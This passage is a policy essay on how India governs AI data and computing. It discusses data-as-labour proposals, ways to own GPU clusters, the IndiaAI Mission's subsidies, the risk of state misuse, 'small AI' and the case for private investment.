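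The committee's plan never became law, and the DPDP Act does not cover non-personal data. In February 2026, the IT for Change researchers said it was still an open question how India would organise and govern data for social good.

### Data as labour

The freelancer's Newsclick article gives the fullest Indian version of the data-as-labour argument that draws on Guha. It distinguishes "direct" labourers, who label data and check a model's output, from "indirect" labourers, whose ordinary writing and pictures become training data. On this account, someone who explains on Reddit how two characters in the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* differ is only chatting, but the explanation becomes labour when a company trains a model on it and sells the result.

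The freelancer's own scheme, which is not Guha's, would have the law recognise both groups and create a category of "public data". Companies could profit from datasets taken from public sources only if they published those datasets as open source. An "intellectual labour bureau" within the existing national labour organisations would fine offenders, force them to publish, and in some cases recommend shutting down their models. It would also examine the work direct labourers actually do and recommend better contracts.

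At present, a company can take posts by the blogger in the DPDP Act's example and keep the dataset to itself. The proposed "public data" rule would require the company to let everyone else use the dataset too. But the blogger would still not be paid, so the rule does not fix the unpaid labour that the article complains about. It might also harm her privacy, because a post she later deleted could survive in a dataset that anyone can download. Universities and small firms would gain most, if they could pay for the compute needed to use the datasets.

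Trip records would fall outside the rule because they come from a private app, not a public source. Drivers would have to rely on the bureau, but the article defines direct labour as covering people who knowingly help to train a model, which does not clearly include drivers. The bureau would be a public body with the power to shut down AI models, and the article does not explain how to keep it independent of the government.

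## Public and private ownership of AI infrastructure

### Guha's proposal

Guha proposes "large, public funded, and distributed AI research, AI public-works, and AI-centric education", along with international cooperation on AI policy. In the copy that gotcha! posted, Guha argues that the market need not drive AI, and that governments could use AI to redistribute wealth and strengthen democratic institutions.

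"Distributed" research could mean research spread across many universities, many countries, or many small computers instead of one large one. Public works are usually projects such as roads and dams that a government pays for, often to create jobs. An AI version could be a state translation service, or a programme that hires people to build one.

Guha also does not say who would own the machines or set priorities. If a public cluster has room to train a model for crop disease or one for tax fraud, but not both, a minister, a panel of scientists or an elected board has to choose. Democratic control also requires some way for the public to overrule that choice. Elections every five years give the public little say over it, because very few people will vote based on how a government allocates processor time.

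### Four ways to own a cluster

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides on access | Who keeps the revenue | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Taxpayers | A ministry or public agency | The treasury or the agency | The government |
| Subsidised private capacity | The company, with taxpayers covering part of users' bills | The government for subsidised hours, the company for the rest | The company | The company, within its contract |
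| Cooperative | Members, perhaps with loans or grants | Members, through an elected board | Members | Members, by vote |
| Private ownership regulated as a utility | Investors at first, then users through regulated prices | The company, which must serve anyone who meets published terms | The company, up to a permitted profit | The company, with the regulator's consent |

Suppose a group of district hospitals relies on a model that reads chest X-rays. If the state owns the computing cluster that runs it, the hospitals may get the service free, but a ministry that is short of money can close it. If a subsidised company owns the cluster, it may drop the hospitals for a richer customer when its government contract ends. The hospitals could own the cluster as a cooperative, much as Indian dairy farmers own some large milk processors, but they would have to raise the money themselves. A utility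 regulator could set the price and forbid the company to drop them, provided the regulator doesn't grow too close to the company.

India's UPI payment system is somewhere between a cooperative and a utility. Vipra (2024) points out in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?* that a consortium of large banks owns the corporation that controls UPI, and that the central bank governs that corporation. Vipra calls UPI "at best quasi-public" but values it because it stops any one company from monopolising the payments protocol. AI would be harder to run this way, since an AI reply takes far more computing than a payment.

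The arrangements also differ in who loses money when machines stand idle. Suppose a cluster of 400 chips costs 1 billion rupees and lasts five years. The purchase costs 200 million rupees a year, electricity and staff cost 100 million, and a regulator allows investors a 10 per cent return, or another 100 million. The cluster therefore has to earn 400 million a year. If customers use 80 per cent of the 3.5 million chip-hours available a year, the price has to be about 143 rupees an hour. If they use only 40 per cent, it rises to about 285. A state owner would pass the shortfall to taxpayers, a cooperative to its members and a utility to its users. A subsidised company would bear it, unless the government promised to buy the unused hours.

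### The IndiaAI Mission

India has mostly chosen to subsidise private capacity. In March 2024, the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (just over a billion dollars) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The government promised "public AI compute infrastructure" of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA. The pool now has more than 38,000 GPUs, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*.

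Companies own these chips. Fourteen firms, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, won bids to supply them, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest bid was nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour. For Nvidia's high-end H100, it was about 140 rupees.

The IT ministry's e-governance division, NeGD (2025), announced that the mission would pay up to 40 per cent of eligible users' costs. At the average bid, a university group would then pay about 69 rupees an hour and the government 46. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) gives a price close to the group's share, about 65 rupees. Official papers give a global rate above 200.

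Companies that build foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, get different terms, but accounts of those terms conflict. An insider quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* says the government covers all their compute. Jain (2025), in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, says the government covers up to 25 per cent of compute costs, partly as grants and partly in return for equity.

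Most of the subsidy money goes to companies that build foundation models. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites a count by the news site ThePrint of subsidies committed up to early October 2026. Foundation-model builders were allotted 10.58 billion of the 12.75 billion rupees, or about 83 per cent. Researchers, students and fellows were allotted 0.8 per cent, and some of them got 18 rupees. Publicly funded research, the first item on Guha's list, gets very little of this money.

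Much of the pool may be idle. An official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government is likely to encourage the companies to sell capacity abroad. By August it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could supply that in about ten days, though the figure seems to exclude the model builders' much larger allotments.

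In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to applicants. If it buys every hour at the average bid, this will cost about 50 billion rupees, almost half the mission's original budget. Taxpayers would then pay for any computing time that goes unused, while the companies would still own the machines.

### The white paper's case for access

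The Principal Scientific Adviser's office published Jain's paper in December 2025, though the paper is not official policy. Jain wants startups, researchers and public institutions to use AI infrastructure "without needing to own it", and argues that state-owned infrastructure alone cannot democratise AI. He proposes common standards that would let users access data and chips held by many providers. The work would start with directories and access rules, and could later include a system for exchanging compute.

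In December 2025, the national repository AIKosh held 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations. A small firm can search this catalogue instead of approaching each organisation, but contributors keep control over how others use their data and can refuse the firm access.

Jain describes the building blocks of AI as "shared public utilities, rather than proprietary assets", but his plan leaves most of them with their present owners and does not give a regulator the power to set prices for everyone. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, argued in The Wire that including people as users "does not redistribute power or value". Her argument is close to Guha's view and is a fair criticism of the white paper. Still, cheap access helps a university that could not otherwise train a model.

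### Which parts are publicly owned

The state owns some AI computing hardware. According to the AI Now Institute, it built the supercomputer AIRAWAT in a central facility to avoid depending on Amazon or Microsoft. AIRAWAT has 656 GPUs, less than 2 per cent of the number in the mission's pool. The government has also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi. It is also building a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for "sovereign and strategic" uses.

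A larger, 8-exaflop machine is planned with foreign partners. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026) names the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a state body, as the Indian partner. The announcement calls the machine "national-scale", but that term does not specify who will own it.

The BharatGen models, led from Guha's university, come closest to the proposal in the essay. Applicants keep the intellectual property in models that the IndiaAI Mission supports, so BharatGen's should stay with a group led by a public university. But the mission also subsidises BharatGen's use of company-owned chips, so a publicly owned model can still depend on private machines. Sarvam, a private startup with the same kind of support, also keeps ownership of its models. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take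 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, the government was set to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised compute. That stake would be too small to let the government direct what Sarvam does.

Private data centres are a much bigger investment. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government paper, lists commitments of 2.9 trillion rupees from Amazon, 1.5 trillion from Microsoft and 1.25 trillion from Google. Together these are more than fifty times the mission's budget, though they also cover training and ordinary cloud services. The public contributes through lost taxes and cheap land. Maharashtra exempts data centres from electricity duty and waives stamp duty, and Karnataka subsidises land. The national budget for 2026–27 added tax cuts. In *India AI Mission* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, expects these cuts to raise data-centre demand more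 than the compute subsidies will.

| Asset | Owner | What the public pays |
|---|---|---|
| The mission's 38,000 GPUs | Companies | Up to 40 per cent of most users' costs |
| Sarvam's models | Sarvam | Compute subsidies |
| BharatGen's models | A group led from IIT Bombay | Compute subsidies |
| AIRAWAT and the system ordered for Delhi | The state | The cost of the machines |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google data centres | The companies | Tax cuts and, in some states, waivers or land subsidies |

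### When the owner is the government

Guha's essay does not discuss how a government might use public AI against its own citizens. A government that owns a computing cluster, and can exempt its agencies from the DPDP Act, could run facial recognition on protest footage without asking a company for help. It could also refuse processor time to researchers who want to measure how often police software misidentifies people. Gujarat's state-run GPU service allocates chips partly by "approved use cases", according to Prokerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). Any public cluster needs a rule like this, but a hostile government could use it to shut out critics.

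Vipra argues that India should not measure digital sovereignty by "the government's autonomy to impose its wishes on its own people". One example is Agri Stack, a government collection of farm databases and platforms. Farmers' groups opposed it because it relies on flawed land records and ignores the social divisions, including caste, that shape who owns land. A farmer whose plot is missing from the records does not benefit from the database being Indian and public. Vipra still wants more public control of digital infrastructure, and less influence for big Indian firms.

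Private ownership is also a weak safeguard, because the government can rent the same chips. But a company can at least refuse to rent them out, while a ministry that owns the cluster doesn't need anyone else's consent.

Guha's word "distributed" suggests a reply, though the essay does not develop it. A volume of papers from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a Delhi think tank, calls for "open, interoperable, and decentralised AI infrastructure" to keep AI a public good. If ten universities and several cooperatives each owned a cluster, researchers turned away by one could apply to another. Kapoor would add data cooperatives, which bargain over data on their members' behalf, and independent audits in the public interest.

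These measures would make abuse harder, but public universities depend on government money, so the government could threaten all ten at once. Ten small clusters also can't easily train a model that needs a single large cluster. Posting a finished model for download protects better against a shutdown, because the government cannot recall every copy, but it doesn't protect against surveillance, since the police can download the model too.

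### Money, speed and small AI

Public bodies may not keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars a year. The mission had trouble spending even what it was promised. It spent 0.19 billion rupees in 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution. The government then cut its 2025–26 allocation from 20 billion to 8 billion rupees and set aside 10 billion for 2026–27. The first year's spending and the next two years' allocations add up to about 18 billion rupees, less than a fifth of the five-year total.

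Subsidised companies have added chips faster than the state did alone, but fewer than the headline numbers suggest. Outlook Business found that, at one stage, only about 17,374 of 34,333 contracted GPUs were installed and working.

Sahdev thinks the government should spend less on chips of any kind and more on data in Indian languages. Competition makes computing cheaper every year without public help, while a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. This is a good argument for renting over owning, since a government that rents can switch to newer chips. The plan to buy five years of GPU time in advance gives up much of that advantage. Ownership would not make India self-sufficient either, because the ministry says GPUs come mainly from one country.

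Vipra advised waiting for strong evidence that generative AI was useful before committing public funds. Models have improved so much since 2024 that there is now much less reason to doubt their usefulness. The idle GPUs are better evidence for the related warning that expensive computing capacity might not justify its cost.

Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, proposes a cheaper approach she calls "small AI". As Newsclick describes it, developers would rely on expert knowledge and an understanding of causes instead of massive datasets. To predict a fungal disease in wheat, for example, an agronomist could specify that the fungus spreads in warm, damp weather. The model would then only have to learn how strongly temperature and humidity matter, perhaps from records of a few hundred fields, rather than the many thousands it might need without that knowledge. The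 Newsclick freelancer suggests that cooperatives or state-owned companies could build these models, so that ordinary people would own them.

Small AI would make public ownership affordable and let farmers or nurses help design the tools they use. But it would not address Guha's main worry, which is about machines that replace a wide range of mental work. The wheat model, for example, cannot write software or answer customers' questions. If the public owned only small models, companies would still own the ones that do most of the automating.

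A public body could instead run large open-weight models on its own chips, without paying to train them. There is demand for this kind of capacity. Business Standard (2026) reported that over 60 per cent of startups requesting GPUs wanted them for inference, or running a trained model.

Sarvam already sells such a service, which includes several Chinese models, and critics asked why a company with public support was building a business on foreign technology. The government replied that its support was for Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Sarvam said it had bought the GPUs for the service with private investment. If so, it has not misused public money, but the dispute shows that a subsidy gives the public little say over a company's other business.

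### The case for private investment

Supporters of private enterprise think the state is bad at choosing what to build. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan want policy to enable "millions of experiments" and let companies fail and try again. They object that committees now give scarce computing time to a few firms, and that distrust between the state and business discourages long-term investment. On this view, a public AI programme would make the same mistake on a larger scale, because officials would choose the projects as well as the recipients. The government also credits foreign and Indian private investors with helping to keep models and data inside the country.

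BehanBox published the opposing view of two IT for Change researchers, who said India's "market-first" and "light touch" approach lets technology companies build "surveillance empires" without safeguards. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also want the market to have rules. They report that underground sellers offer stolen AI prompts and replies for around $1,000 a terabyte, some of which reveal the internet addresses of core banking systems. They complain that India has no mature security standard for companies that run AI models for others.

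The mission's bids of 115 rupees, when the global rate is above 200, are weaker evidence that competition works than they seem. An official told Business Standard that the companies would have to charge other customers more, and without government purchases or foreign buyers they may not be able to keep the chips in use. Investment by Amazon, Microsoft and Google is better evidence for the market, since they spend their own money.

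Their data centres still need a lot of public help, including electricity. Data centres use about 0.5 per cent of India's power, and Jain reports that this could reach nearly 3 per cent by 2030. State governments can ask for something in return, as Tamil Nadu already does by limiting its data-centre incentives to operators that get at least 30 per cent of their energy from renewable sources. It could also require these operators to reserve some computing time for universities at a fixed price, which would cost the state far less than buying the computers itself.
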